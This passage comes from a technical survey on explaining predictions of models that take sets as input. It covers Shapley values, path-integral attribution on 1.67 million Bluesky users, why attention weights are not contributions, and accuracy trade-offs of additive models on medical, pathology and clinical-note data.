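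The three rules differ in how they treat the interaction between the malignant patches. Let p and q be 1 if the first and second malignant patches, respectively, are present and 0 if not. The detector's output is then p + q − pq. Each patch adds 1 when present, and the interaction term −pq subtracts 1 when both are present, which prevents double counting. Testing a patch alone leaves out the interaction, so each patch gets 1. Leave-one-out assigns the whole interaction to each patch, so each gets 1 − 1 = 0. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so each gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, recommend this equal split as the more intuitive definition of the Shapley value.

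Now suppose the detector requires both malignant patches, so that its output is pq. Leave-one-out gives each patch 1 and testing each alone gives 0, the reverse of the previous case. The Shapley values are still 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Someone who sees only these values cannot tell whether either patch alone would have been enough or both were necessary.

### Computing Shapley values

The usual definition imagines the items arriving one at a time. If v(S) is the model's output for the subset S, the Shapley value of item i in a set of n items is

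φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of items in S. The first bracket is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the items in S come before i. The second is the change in output when i joins S. For the first malignant patch in the at-least-one detector, the output changes only if the second malignant patch has not yet arrived. The only subsets that meet this condition are the empty set, with a share of 1/3, and the set containing only the healthy patch, with a share of 1/6, for a total of 1/2.

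Lloyd Shapley introduced this rule in 1953 and proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions at once:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the output minus the output for the empty set.
- Symmetry: items that always have the same effect get the same credit.
- Dummy: an item that never changes the output gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a model adds up the outputs of two others, its credits are the sums of theirs.

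Leave-one-out satisfies all of these except efficiency. In the example its credits add up to 0, although the detector's output is 1.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of items. Three patches have 8 subsets, 20 have about a million, and a shopper's 55 orders have about 36 quadrillion, so researchers approximate. The simplest method draws random arrival orders and averages the change in output when each item is added. KernelSHAP instead runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits an additive model to the results by weighted least squares. Each subset of s items out of n gets a weight proportional to 1/[C(n, s) · s(n − s)]. With four items, a subset of one or three therefore gets twice the weight of a subset of two. FastSHAP trains a network to predict the Shapley values for any input directly, which moves most of the computation to training.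 Enouen and Liu train an additive model whose terms are the Shapley values.

All these methods need a way to remove an input. Many set models accept sets of any size, so one can delete an item. For models with fixed inputs, Enouen and Liu describe three substitutes: replace the input with a reference value, draw a replacement from the data regardless of the other inputs, or draw one that is plausible given the inputs that remain.

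The choice of replacement can change which items get credit. Suppose a patient's two thermometers always agree, and the model reads only the first. If the replacement is chosen without regard to the other reading, the first reading gets all the credit. If the replacement has to be plausible given the other reading, removing the first reading has no effect as long as the second remains, because the second determines its value. Each reading then gets half the credit, even though the model never uses the second. The first method describes the model's formula, and the second method also reflects relationships in the data.

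### Path integrals and a study of 1.67 million users

Path-integral attribution avoids running the model on many subsets. It starts with all items at a baseline and raises them together to their actual values, recording how much of the change in output comes from each item. For a function f of items with one feature each, the credit of item i is

φᵢ = (zᵢ − z⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂zᵢ (z⁰ + τ(z − z⁰)) dτ

Here zᵢ is the item's value, z⁰ is the baseline, and τ runs from 0 (all items at the baseline) to 1 (all items at their actual values). The derivative ∂f/∂zᵢ measures how strongly the output responds to item i at each point. If an item has several features, its contribution is the sum of the results for those features.

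How much credit each number gets can depend on the path taken from the baseline. Suppose the output is the product of two numbers, 3 and 2, and the baseline is 0 for both. Raising both in proportion, along the straight path, gives each number 3 of the 6 points. Raising the first number to 3 before raising the second leaves the product at 0, so the second number gets all 6 points. The straight path often agrees with the Shapley value, as it does here, but not always. If the output is z₁z₂(z₁ + z₂) and the numbers are 2 and 1, the straight path divides the 6 points into 3.33 and 2.67, while the Shapley value gives 3 to each.

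*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), by researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities, applies this method to very large sets. Simulations of social networks increasingly use language models as agents, and the researchers wanted to know which agents drive a collective result such as polarization. Their largest test used real people instead of simulated agents: 1,671,587 active users of the social network Bluesky over 14 days in April 2026. It covered five topics, including a golf tournament and US tariffs.

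The researchers described each user by three numbers: the logarithms of the user's followers, posts on the topic and replies received. Four formulas each combined these numbers into one output for the whole population. One is an average, and the others measure the topic's "heat" and the variance and inequality between users. The heat formula multiplies the averages of the three numbers, adds 1 and takes the logarithm. For these formulas, the researchers could solve the integral by hand, so computing the contributions of a million users took about 9 milliseconds. Estimating Shapley values from 1,000 random samples took about 15 minutes on the same computer.

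The researchers then compared the full population with two kinds of 100-user samples. One kind was drawn from the most visible 5 percent of users, to imitate small studies that choose prominent accounts, and the other was random. The credit for heat on a technology topic was as follows.

| Group by number of followers | All 1,671,587 users | 100 visible users | 100 random users |
|---|---|---|---|
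| Top 1 percent | 3.7% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Next 9 percent | 19.9% | 36.7% | 9.7% |
| Remaining 90 percent | 76.4% | 52.0% | 89.5% |

In the visible samples, the top 1 percent received too much credit for all five topics and all four formulas. For the plain average, their share of the credit rose from 2.1 percent to about 22 percent. Most of the error thus comes from choosing an unrepresentative sample, and this error appears even in an additive model.

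In an additive model, multiplying every share from a sample by the same number gives the full-population shares. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* proves that this can fail when items interact. Suppose three items have the values 1, 1 and 2, and the output is the sum of the products of all pairs, which is 5. Splitting each product equally gives shares of 30, 30 and 40 percent. Without the second item, the only product is 2, and the two remaining items get 50 percent each. The first item's share grew by a factor of 5/3 and the third's by 5/4, so no single factor can correct both. On the Bluesky data, the best single factor left a relative error of 10 to 30 percent for heat, about 90 percent for variance and 97 to 98 percent for inequality. Users within each sample nevertheless kept almost the same ranking.

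The study also attributed the output of a Deep Sets network with mean pooling, trained to imitate the heat formula. Computing the credits for all 1,671,587 users took 17 seconds. The top 10 percent received 20 percent of the credit in the full population and 67 percent in the visible samples. A standard 30-point approximation of the integral missed the total by 39 percent, and the researchers needed 120 points, concentrated near the baseline, to reduce the error to 0.3 percent. Anyone using path integrals can check for this error by comparing the sum of the credits with the change in output.

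Rankings were fairly stable across different paths and formulas, but this was tested only on small simulations. In a simulation with 20 agents, the rankings from the straight path and from a path that raises the agents one after another in random order had a correlation of 0.95 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order). With 1,000 agents, the correlation was above 0.999. Three different output formulas for the 1,000 agents gave correlations between 0.90 and 0.99, and on average at least 9 of the top 10 agents were the same.

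The baseline mattered much more. For 10,000 Bluesky users, a baseline of zero and a baseline of the average user gave the same ranking. Using each user's first-day values instead lowered the correlation with either ranking to 0.08. That baseline measures changes since the first day instead of overall activity, so the drop is less surprising than it sounds. But a report that names the most influential users without stating its baseline omits a choice that can reorder nearly the whole list.

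The large share of credit given to ordinary users also needs careful interpretation. The heat formula divides a third of all credit among users in proportion to the logarithm of their followers, even if they never posted about the topic. The researchers say that the shares are not claims about what would have happened without particular users. They also have not tested the method on a million agents run by language models, as their largest simulation had 1,000.

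### Why an attention weight is not a contribution

An attention weight is only part of an item's effect, although attention weights look like a simpler solution because they are positive and add up to 1. With a linear readout, the output is a weighted average of the readout's scores for the items' vectors, plus a constant. Suppose the constant is 0 and there are two items, one with weight 0.9 and score 0, and the other with weight 0.1 and score 10. The output is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and all of it comes from the item with the smaller weight.

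Multiplying each item's weight by its score is better, but it still doesn't predict what happens when an item is removed, because softmax makes the remaining weights add up to 1 again. Suppose one item has weight 0.9 and score 0, and another has weight 0.1 and score 10. The output is 1, and the first item adds nothing to it. Removing that item raises the second item's weight to 1 and the output to 10.

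| | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight times score | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in output when removed | −9 | 1 |
| Output when alone | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley value (empty set = 0) | −4.5 | 5.5 |

The products also depend on a baseline. Adding 5 to both scores and subtracting 5 from the constant leaves the output unchanged for every set, because the weights always add up to 1. But the products are now 4.5 and 1.5, so the first item seems to matter most. An engineer who reports such products has to say what a score of zero means.

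A nonlinear readout makes an item's contribution harder to define, because the effect of each product then depends on the others. If the network lets items interact before pooling, each weight applies to a vector that already mixes information from several items.

### What attributions can't predict

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this can fail completely. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's credits add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. A linear method, applied to an additive model, gives each input the credit that its own term would get alone. SHAP, the widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which uses a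 path integral along a straight line, have both properties.

Suppose a model with one input outputs 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the actual value of 1. Completeness requires the input's credit to be 1, whether the output rises steadily or climbs to 2 halfway and is falling by the time the input reaches 1. But a small further increase in the input raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many inputs. If the models are flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, no test based only on such credits is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to small changes in an input from its current value.

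A credit of zero is equally hard to interpret, because an item can have a Shapley value of 0 and still affect the result. Suppose a drug raises a patient's risk score by 1 point when taken alone and lowers it by 1 point when taken with a second drug. Its Shapley value in that pair is 0 because the two effects cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose authors nevertheless took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the result.

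Attribution is still useful in some cases despite the theorems. Linear models are an exception to them, and the ordinary gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For example, someone who wants to know whether deleting the pram would change a shopper's recommendations can delete it and compare the results. This answers the question for that model and shopper without a rule for dividing credit.

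Enouen and Liu reply that one can tell when SHAP is reliable. They proved that it succeeds on every such question exactly when the possible models contain no interactions. They therefore suggest training an additive model on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy. If it falls well short, the explanations probably hide important interactions. The gap was large on a task of classifying birds in photographs. However, they also proved that when inputs are correlated, even an additive model can contain interactions in the statistical sense that matters for SHAP, so the check is not conclusive.

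### Correlated items

Correlation also makes additive terms ambiguous, even with a fixed baseline. Suppose every past customer bought both a pram and a car seat, or neither. One model might give the pram 2 points and the car seat 0, and another might give each of them 1 point. Their predictions are identical for all past customers, so we cannot tell from the data which is right. The predictions differ only for a future customer who buys just one of the two items.

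Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data. They computed an outcome from three variables, plus noise. One of the three, X₅, was almost equal to the square of a fourth variable, X₃. An additive neural network trained on the three correct variables had an average error of 0.528. When they replaced X₅ with X₃, the error was 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. The two models use different variables but predict the outcome almost equally well. Penalties that discourage correlation between terms can't be used to determine which explanation is right. If two inputs are identical, such a penalty makes the model use only one, chosen arbitrarily.

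The contributions inside each trained model are still exact. If a shop uses the model that gives the pram 2 points, the pram did add 2 points to that customer's score. The ambiguity is in what we can infer about the world from the contributions, and in whether they will be the same after the shop retrains its model.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when two inputs are interchangeable, no ranking of inputs can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, which here means that it ranks every pair without ties. Which of the two inputs a model relies on more varies between training runs. A faithful ranking therefore changes from run to run, and a stable one has to be wrong about some models or declare a tie. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68 percent.

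Their remedy is to train about 25 models, average the Shapley values, and report ties where the data cannot separate two inputs. This is reasonable advice for someone studying which kinds of purchases predict churn, but it doesn't help a customer who asks why she saw baby clothes, because that decision came from a single model.

### Explanations with a guarantee

Another approach looks for a small group of inputs that guarantees the decision, instead of dividing credit. When these inputs are fixed, the result must stay the same however the others vary within a chosen range. For the at-least-one detector, a single malignant patch is enough. Either of the two malignant patches would do, so this kind of explanation still involves a choice.

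In additive neural networks, finding the smallest group is manageable. The number of checks by a verifier, a program that proves properties of a network, grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that when terms can depend on several inputs, the problem becomes as hard as for unrestricted networks, even if each term is limited to a fixed number of inputs. Under standard assumptions, the worst case needs exponentially many checks.

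The first of two ways around this is a stricter standard that checks each term separately. In one example, an input x₂ appears in two terms. If x₂ is 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the decision is safe without fixing x₂. The stricter standard lets x₂ be 0 in one term and 1 in the other, which gives a total of −4 and makes the method fix x₂ unnecessarily. The result is always valid but may be larger than it needs to be.

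The second way requires the inputs to fall into small groups that don't interact. The method then finds the smallest explanation without a stricter standard. On each of nine tabular datasets, with terms of up to two inputs, its explanations were smaller on average than those of two simpler methods. For HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, they contained 21 percent of the inputs, compared with 55 and 62 percent for the simpler methods. The stricter standard gave the smallest explanations on only four of the nine datasets, though it was usually much faster than the simpler methods.

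Refaeli and colleagues worked with tables with a fixed list of inputs. Their results don't carry over easily to attention pooling because softmax makes each item's weight depend on the scores of all the others, so the items form one large group instead of many small ones.

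## Models built to be traceable, compared with unrestricted ones

Engineers can build a model whose structure makes each item's contribution visible, instead of explaining a finished model. This usually requires restricting how items can combine, which may reduce accuracy if the right answer depends on combinations. Several research groups have measured the difference in accuracy by running restricted and unrestricted models on the same data, including product reviews, blood tests, tissue slides and clinical notes.

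### One score per item

In *Interpretable Set Functions*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) at Google Research kept the three-step design, with a mean for pooling, but built the encoder and readout from parts that an engineer can inspect. Suppose the model uses a product's customer reviews to predict how many units will sell. The encoder first converts each feature of a review, such as its star rating or word count, into a number between 0 and 1. It does this with a separate curve for each feature, called a calibrator, which is made of straight pieces and so is easy to plot. A lookup table then combines the converted features into a score, interpolating between its entries. The model averages the scores of all reviews, and the readout turns the average into a sales forecast.

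In the trained model, the curve for star ratings was no higher at two stars than at one, and about the same at three stars as at four. The main difference was between five stars and anything lower. The curve for word counts was flat below 25 words and above 50, so only differences within that range mattered.

Engineers can also require that a model's prediction never falls when a chosen feature rises. Cotter and colleagues did this for star ratings, so a better rating can never lower the prediction. This guarantee, called a monotonic constraint, holds for every possible input, whereas an attribution describes only one prediction.

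The encoder gives each review K scores. With K = 1, the pooled vector has one dimension, far fewer than the theorems require for arbitrary functions. An engineer can then sort the reviews by score and see whether one dominates. K = 1 still allows variations on the maximum, minimum and geometric mean. A weighted average whose weights add up to 1 needs K = 2, with one number for the numerator and one for the denominator.

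The scores are not exact contributions, because the readout may be nonlinear. If the readout is increasing, deleting a review with a below-average score never lowers the forecast, as long as the other scores stay the same. In the sales model, deleting a review changes the other scores, because each review's features include the total number of reviews.

With K = 1, an engineer can see the score the model gives each item. In one of Cotter and colleagues' examples, the model judged whether a French recipe with six ingredients was Mexican. Its items were combinations of up to three ingredients that had occurred often enough in the training data. Salt, water and fennel bulb scored −0.005, salt, water and sugar −0.156, and grapefruit juice 0.075. The average was about −0.03, slightly against Mexican. Grapefruit juice was the only evidence in favor, and its score was based on ten training recipes,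 two of them Mexican.

### Sales forecasts and search queries

For the sales forecasts, Cotter and colleagues used data from a luxury goods company on products with 1 to 55 reviews each. They trained the models on 156 products from one six-month period, validated them on 169 from the next and tested them on 200 from the one after that. The table gives the average error in units sold.

| Model | Training | Validation | Test |
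|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model on averaged features | 3,308 | 3,771 | 8,221 |
| Deep Sets | 562 | 2,377 | 8,323 |
| Traceable model, K = 1 | 3,054 | 3,454 | 7,502 |
| Traceable model, K above 1 | 2,646 | 2,894 | 7,737 |

The K = 1 model had the lowest test error, but this is weak evidence. Deep Sets had the lowest error in the validation period and the highest six months later. Every model's error more than doubled between the two periods, so the change in the market mattered more than the choice of model. The test set had only 200 products, 156 of which were also in the training data. The result shows how a flexible model can overfit a tiny dataset, since Deep Sets had by far the lowest training error.

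The second case study is more informative because it has 500,000 search queries. The task was to predict whether a user wanted a certain type of result. The items were the words and short phrases in the query, each with ten features. Deep Sets and the K = 1 model both scored a test accuracy of 0.643, and the model with a larger K scored 0.646. These results are practically the same, because with 50,000 test queries each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.002. An ordinary neural network that received only the averaged features scored 0.624.

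On two of three public datasets, the bottleneck reduced performance little or not at all. For recipes, the K = 1 model's first guess at the cuisine was right 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 72.9 percent for K = 4 and 70.7 percent for Deep Sets. The items in these models were already combinations of ingredients, with statistics from the training data, which helped the models account for interactions.

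### SuperMAN and mixed medical records

The sales model uses the same encoder for every item, which is a problem for mixed sets such as a patient's blood tests. Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues (2025), in *SUPERMAN*, designed an additive model for such data. SuperMAN, short for Super Mixing Additive Networks, works as follows:

- It arranges all results of one type, such as potassium, as a graph. Each result is a node, and the connections record how much time passed between results.
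- A neural network ψ scores the value of each result. A second network r decides how strongly a result counts at the time of another. The node for result j gets hⱼ = Σ r(t_w − tⱼ) ψ(x_w), where the sum runs over all results w of that type, and t and x are their times and values.
- Adding up the nodes gives one vector for the potassium signal.
- If the designer has put several signals in one group, a Deep Sets model combines their vectors, so they can interact freely.
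- The model adds up the vectors of all groups and then their coordinates to get a single risk score.

A signal has an exact contribution to the score only if it is alone in its group. Otherwise, only the group as a whole has one. A hospital that groups two inflammation tests can see how much they added to the risk score together, but not how much each test added.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also report an exact contribution for each measurement in an ungrouped signal, which is the value of its node. However, that value can depend on other measurements. Suppose an early potassium result has a score of 4 and a later one has a score of 0, and the early result counts fully at its own time and half at the later time. The early node is then 4 and the later node is 2, for a total of 6. The later result gets 2 points, although all 6 come from the value of the early one. Deleting the early result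 lowers the total by 6, and deleting the later one lowers it by 2. The potassium signal clearly contributes 6, but the two results interact, so dividing the 6 points between them again requires a rule.

Grouping lets the model represent functions that an additive model cannot. Suppose a patient is at risk when exactly one of two tests is abnormal. An additive model scores the first test a when normal and b when abnormal, scores the second c or d, and predicts a risk if the sum exceeds a threshold τ. For the predictions to be correct, a + c and b + d must each be at most τ, so a + b + c + d is at most 2τ. But b + c and a + d must each exceed τ, so the same total must exceed 2τ, which is impossible. A grouped model can count the abnormal tests, s, and return s(2 − s), which is 1 when exactly one test is abnormal and 0 otherwise.

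Bechler-Speicher and colleagues conclude that grouping makes the model strictly more expressive. Their example proves that grouping lets the model compute new functions, but not that it can still compute all the old ones. Signals in the same group share an encoder, and the Deep Sets step ignores their order. The model therefore can't compute the difference between two signals within a group unless the measurements are labeled by type, whereas it can do so easily with separate encoders.

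### What grouping gained for Crohn's disease

The larger of the two experiments on medical data used Danish health registries. The models used earlier results from 17 routine tests to distinguish 8,567 people who later developed Crohn's disease from an equal number of controls. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if a model finds most of the true cases with few false alarms. Random guessing scores the percentage of positive cases, which is 50 here, and a perfect model scores 100. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds.

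| Model | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| SuperMAN, seven clinical groups | 83.93 ± 0.27 |
| GRU-D, a recurrent network | 83.36 ± 0.40 |
| mTAND, an attention model | 83.17 ± 0.67 |
| Raindrop, a graph network | 82.60 ± 0.82 |
| SuperMAN, mostly pairs | 81.50 ± 1.3 |
| SuperMAN, no groups | 79.66 ± 0.96 |
| SuperMAN, standard test panels | 79.06 ± 3.4 |
| SuperMAN, groups derived from data | 79.04 ± 7.8 |
| SuperMAN, broad groups | 75.21 ± 2.3 |

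The best version of SuperMAN narrowly beat all eight unrestricted models in the paper, including Horn and colleagues' attention-pooling model for hospital measurements, which scored 71.22. But the version without groups, the only one that gives each of the 17 tests a separate contribution, scored 3.7 points below GRU-D. This is the clearest measurement of how much full traceability lowers performance on a mixed set. Using seven clinical groups more than closed the gap, but only platelets, hemoglobin and iron kept separate contributions.

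Three of the five groupings did worse than no groups, so grouping alone doesn't explain the gain. The shared encoder may be one reason for it. When the researchers kept the best groups but replaced the Deep Sets step with a plain mean, AUPRC fell by about 20 percent, to well below that of the version without groups. The researchers also used validation data to choose the grouping from six options. Someone modeling a new disease without validation data could easily pick a grouping that is less accurate and less traceable than using no groups.

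The restrictions may also make the model more robust. When the researchers added random noise at one of several strengths to new patients' test results, SuperMAN's AUPRC fell by 0.4 percent, compared with 10.8 percent for mTAND and 40.6 percent for Raindrop.

The intensive-care test is harder to interpret. It used 36 signals from the first 48 hours of 11,988 patients' stays to predict whether a stay would exceed 72 hours. SuperMAN scored 97.41 ± 0.38 over three seeds, and DGM², the best of the eight other models, scored 97.00 ± 0.40. The 0.41-point difference is about one standard deviation. About 93 percent of the stays exceeded 72 hours, so random guessing would have scored about 93, barely below mTAND's 93.02.

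Bechler-Speicher and colleagues don't report a score without grouping for intensive care. They describe their final grouping as one group plus 29 single signals, but then list nine groups that cover all 36 signals. Most signals keep their own contributions under the first description, but none do under the second.

*Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025), a shorter workshop paper, tests an earlier version of the model on the same intensive-care data with a more informative measure, AUROC. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50 however common positive cases are. The model scored 76.64 ± 1.2 over three seeds, compared with 72.5 ± 2.4 for the best alternative. However, the workshop paper describes the task as predicting death in the hospital, not length of stay, so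 the two results can't support each other until the researchers clarify which label they used.

### Additive models for tissue slides

In standard attention pooling, the readout is applied to the weighted sum of all patch vectors, so the output is ρ(Σ aₖhₖ). Additive multiple instance learning (Additive MIL), which Javed and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the readout to each weighted patch and then adds up the results, which gives Σ ρ(aₖhₖ). The slide's score is therefore the exact sum of one term per patch. The attention weights still depend on all the patches, though, so deleting one patch changes the terms of the others.

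A map of patch scores shows a pathologist where the evidence is but doesn't identify it. Two related designs therefore attribute the slide's score to visual concepts. ProtoMIL, from *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025), finds the concepts automatically with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each patch vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a concept, and its coefficient is the concept's strength in that patch. The dictionary had 2,048 entries, but only 74 were active across 7.7 million patches. Pathologists could name a concept by looking at the ten patches that activated it most strongly. ProtoMIL multiplies each concept strength by the patch's attention weight and the concept's weight in a linear readout, then adds up these products and a constant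 to get the slide's score.

Concept MIL, from *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (Sun, Tessier and colleagues, 2025), starts with named concepts. The language model GPT-4o suggested features of tumor tissue, such as "enlarged nuclei", and a pathologist refined the list. A model trained on pathology images and captions scores how well each patch of a slide image matches each phrase. An ordinary attention model selects 20 patches, and a linear model combines their concept scores into the output.

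Both papers compared their design with Additive MIL and three unrestricted models. The two datasets are Camelyon16, which has images of lymph nodes that may contain breast cancer, and PANDA, which has images of prostate biopsies. The table gives AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Camelyon16, Concept MIL paper | Camelyon16, ProtoMIL paper | PANDA, Concept MIL paper | PANDA, ProtoMIL paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
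| Attention pooling | 0.929 | 0.908 | 0.972 | 0.953 |
| CLAM, a more elaborate attention model | 0.978 | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.979 |
| TransMIL, which lets patches interact | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.969 | 0.977 |
| Additive MIL | 0.856 | 0.883 | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| Concept MIL | 0.916 | | 0.977 | |
| ProtoMIL | | 0.918 | | 0.970 |

On PANDA, with about 1,060 test slides, the three traceable models scored within 0.025 of the best model and matched or nearly matched plain attention pooling. On Camelyon16, all three scored 0.05 to 0.12 below CLAM, but that dataset has only 129 test slides, so a single slide changes the accuracy by about 0.008. Neither paper reports repeated runs. The two papers trained the same attention model with different settings, and its score differed by about 0.02 on each dataset, so a gap of that size between two designs is weak evidence that one is better.

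The Concept MIL paper also tested the two halves of its model separately on Camelyon16. The attention half, which is less traceable, had an accuracy of 0.938 alone, compared with 0.623 for the concept half alone and 0.898 for the full model. The full model depends on the attention half because the concepts work only after the right patches have been found, and the concepts' contributions don't explain why the attention half chose those 20 patches.

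To check the concepts, three pathologists each chose the five most important ones for ten slides from each dataset. On Camelyon16, the model and a pathologist shared 49 percent of their top five concepts on average, while two pathologists shared 62 percent. Random choice from the list of 13 concepts would give 38 percent. On PANDA, which had 14 concepts, the model and a pathologist shared 36 percent on average, the same as random choice, while two pathologists shared 49 percent. So even when we know exactly which concepts a model uses, they may not be the ones doctors would use.

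ProtoMIL's concepts let researchers correct the model. Three of the ten concepts that contributed most on PANDA had no diagnostic value and reflected blurred areas and tissue borders. The researchers set these and other irrelevant concepts to zero and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 0.907 to 0.926 on Camelyon16 and stayed at 0.916 on PANDA, while AUROC fell by only about 0.005 on both.

Researchers can also keep the architecture unchanged and train for better explanations. *CAR-MIL* (2026) reports that an earlier method, CIA-MIL, which optimizes only explainability, can lose accuracy. But in *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) trained nine existing models on nine datasets to select patches that are both sufficient and necessary for the prediction. The average Macro-F1, which balances missed cases and false alarms across classes, rose by 0.024, so evidence and predictions can improve together,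 at least on slides.

### Additive language models for clinical notes

A language model normally processes a whole clinical note at once, so any word can affect how it represents any other. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) introduces CALM, which processes each section of a note, such as "present illness" or "allergies", as a separate item. The same language model encodes every section, and a small classifier for that type of section turns the encoding into a score. CALM averages these scores and adds a constant. Because no section affects another's score, each section's contribution to the final score is exact.

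K and colleagues compared CALM with ordinary fine-tuning of the same language models, using intensive-care records from the MIMIC databases. In predicting death in the hospital from admission notes with eight sections, CALM had a lower AUPRC for all seven language models, by 0.9 to 5.3 points on the 100-point scale and by about 3 on average. With the largest model, Qwen3-8B, CALM scored 49.6 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 53.2. When the researchers turned the notes into answers to 50 questions, the average gap was about 2 points. When the models used long discharge notes to predict death within 30 days of leaving the hospital, CALM was slightly better for all four models tested, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

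On the admission notes, the gap grew with model size within the Qwen3 family, from 0.9 points for the smallest model to 2.4 and 3.6 for the larger two. Larger language models may be better at using connections between sections, in which case separating the sections would reduce performance more as models improve. But the gap did not show the same steady rise on the question-and-answer data, so this is only a possibility.

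K and colleagues tried two ways to close the gap. One adds a term for every pair of sections, which lets the model account for, say, a lab value that is worrying at a certain age. They tested four settings on five language models. At least one setting beat plain CALM for four of the five models, but none did for Phi-3.5-mini, and many individual settings made results worse.

The other way leaves CALM fully additive but trains it to imitate the unrestricted model's predictions. This reduced the average gap from 2.8 points to 0.6, so much of the original gap came from how CALM learned, not from what an additive model can represent. The 0.6 figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best of three settings for each language model, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

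The exact contributions also showed that CALM gave different risk scores to "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing. A doctor who sees only a patient's final risk score could not notice this.

### Keeping a vector for every item

All the designs so far condense the set before making a decision. Late interaction instead keeps one vector per item and compares these vectors with the query when it arrives. The best-known example is ColBERT, a search model that Omar Khattab and Matei Zaharia introduced in 2020. For each word in the query, ColBERT finds the most similar word vector in the document, then adds up these similarities to score the document.

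Every part of the score comes from one identifiable item. Suppose a shop compares a pack of baby clothes with a customer's purchases and gets similarities of 0.8 for the pram, 0.7 for the car seat and 0.1 for the dog food. The score is the highest of these, 0.8, and comes entirely from the pram. But deleting the pram lowers the score only to 0.7, because the car seat takes its place. In text search, the language model also mixes information between words before producing their vectors, so part of the credit given to one word belongs to its neighbors.

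The main drawback is storage. The median customer in the Amazon experiment would need 42,240 numbers instead of 768. At four bytes per number, 100 million such customers would take about 17 terabytes instead of 0.3. A shop can avoid most of this by storing only product codes and looking up the vectors in its catalog, since many customers buy the same products. A search engine can't do this because a word's vector depends on the text around it, but engineers can shorten or compress the vectors. Both also need more computation per query. For the median customer, a shop would make 55 comparisons for each candidate product instead of one.

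Late interaction can be traceable without losing accuracy, because it keeps more information than a single vector. But adding up best matches still restricts the model, because each purchase is compared with the new product separately, unless an earlier step has combined information across purchases.

### Tasks that depend on combinations

The measured gaps are mostly small, but most of the tasks suit additive models. A slide is positive if any part of it contains a tumor, so adding up evidence from each patch is a natural way to find one. Old age and a history of cancer each raise the risk of death on their own. None of these papers tested its design on a task built so that items change each other's meaning. CALM's pairwise terms helped only a little, which could mean that such interactions are rare in clinical notes or that the terms were too simple to capture them.

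Every design except Additive MIL was tested by its inventors, who had reason to tune it carefully. Additive MIL was tested by researchers promoting competing designs, and it scored lowest on Camelyon16 in both of their papers. Among the comparisons on reviews, slides and notes, only SuperMAN's reports the spread over repeated runs, and it used three seeds.

When the answer does depend on a combination, the loss of accuracy can be much larger than any of these gaps. In the example with two tests, where a patient is at risk if exactly one is abnormal, suppose all four combinations of results are equally common. An additive model can classify at most three of the four correctly, so its accuracy can't exceed 75 percent, however much data it has. A model that uses the two results in combination can reach 100 percent.

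## Tests on artificial sets with known answers

On real data, nobody knows for certain which items should determine a model's output. For example, a shopper's purchase history has no label marking the purchase that best predicts the next one. With artificial sets, researchers write the rule that gives each set its label, so they know which items decided it. They can also change an irrelevant item and check whether the model's output changes. Knowing the rule isn't enough to tell which items a model used, since the model can reach the right label in another way.

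### Bags of handwritten digits

Ilse and colleagues filled bags with images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A bag was positive if it held at least one 9, chosen because it is easy to mistake for a 4 or a 7. The bags held 10, 50 or 100 images on average, and the researchers trained the models on 50 to 500 labeled bags. With few training bags, attention pooling predicted the labels of 1,000 new bags much better than mean or maximum pooling. With enough training data, all the models did about equally well.

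A picture in the same paper encouraged readers to treat attention weights as explanations. It shows a bag of 13 digits that the model correctly labeled positive, with high weights on all the nines. This is evidence for that reading, because nobody had told the model which digits were nines. But the reported scores measured only bag labels, and the task is about as easy as possible for attention. A single 9 decides the label, and a network can judge each digit without looking at the rest. The weights also add up to 1 in every bag, so in a bag of ten digits with no 9, the average weight is still 0.1, and the digit with the highest weight can look like evidence for the label.

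### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined attention in networks trained on text, where the items are words. The texts included movie reviews, news articles and hospital notes. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

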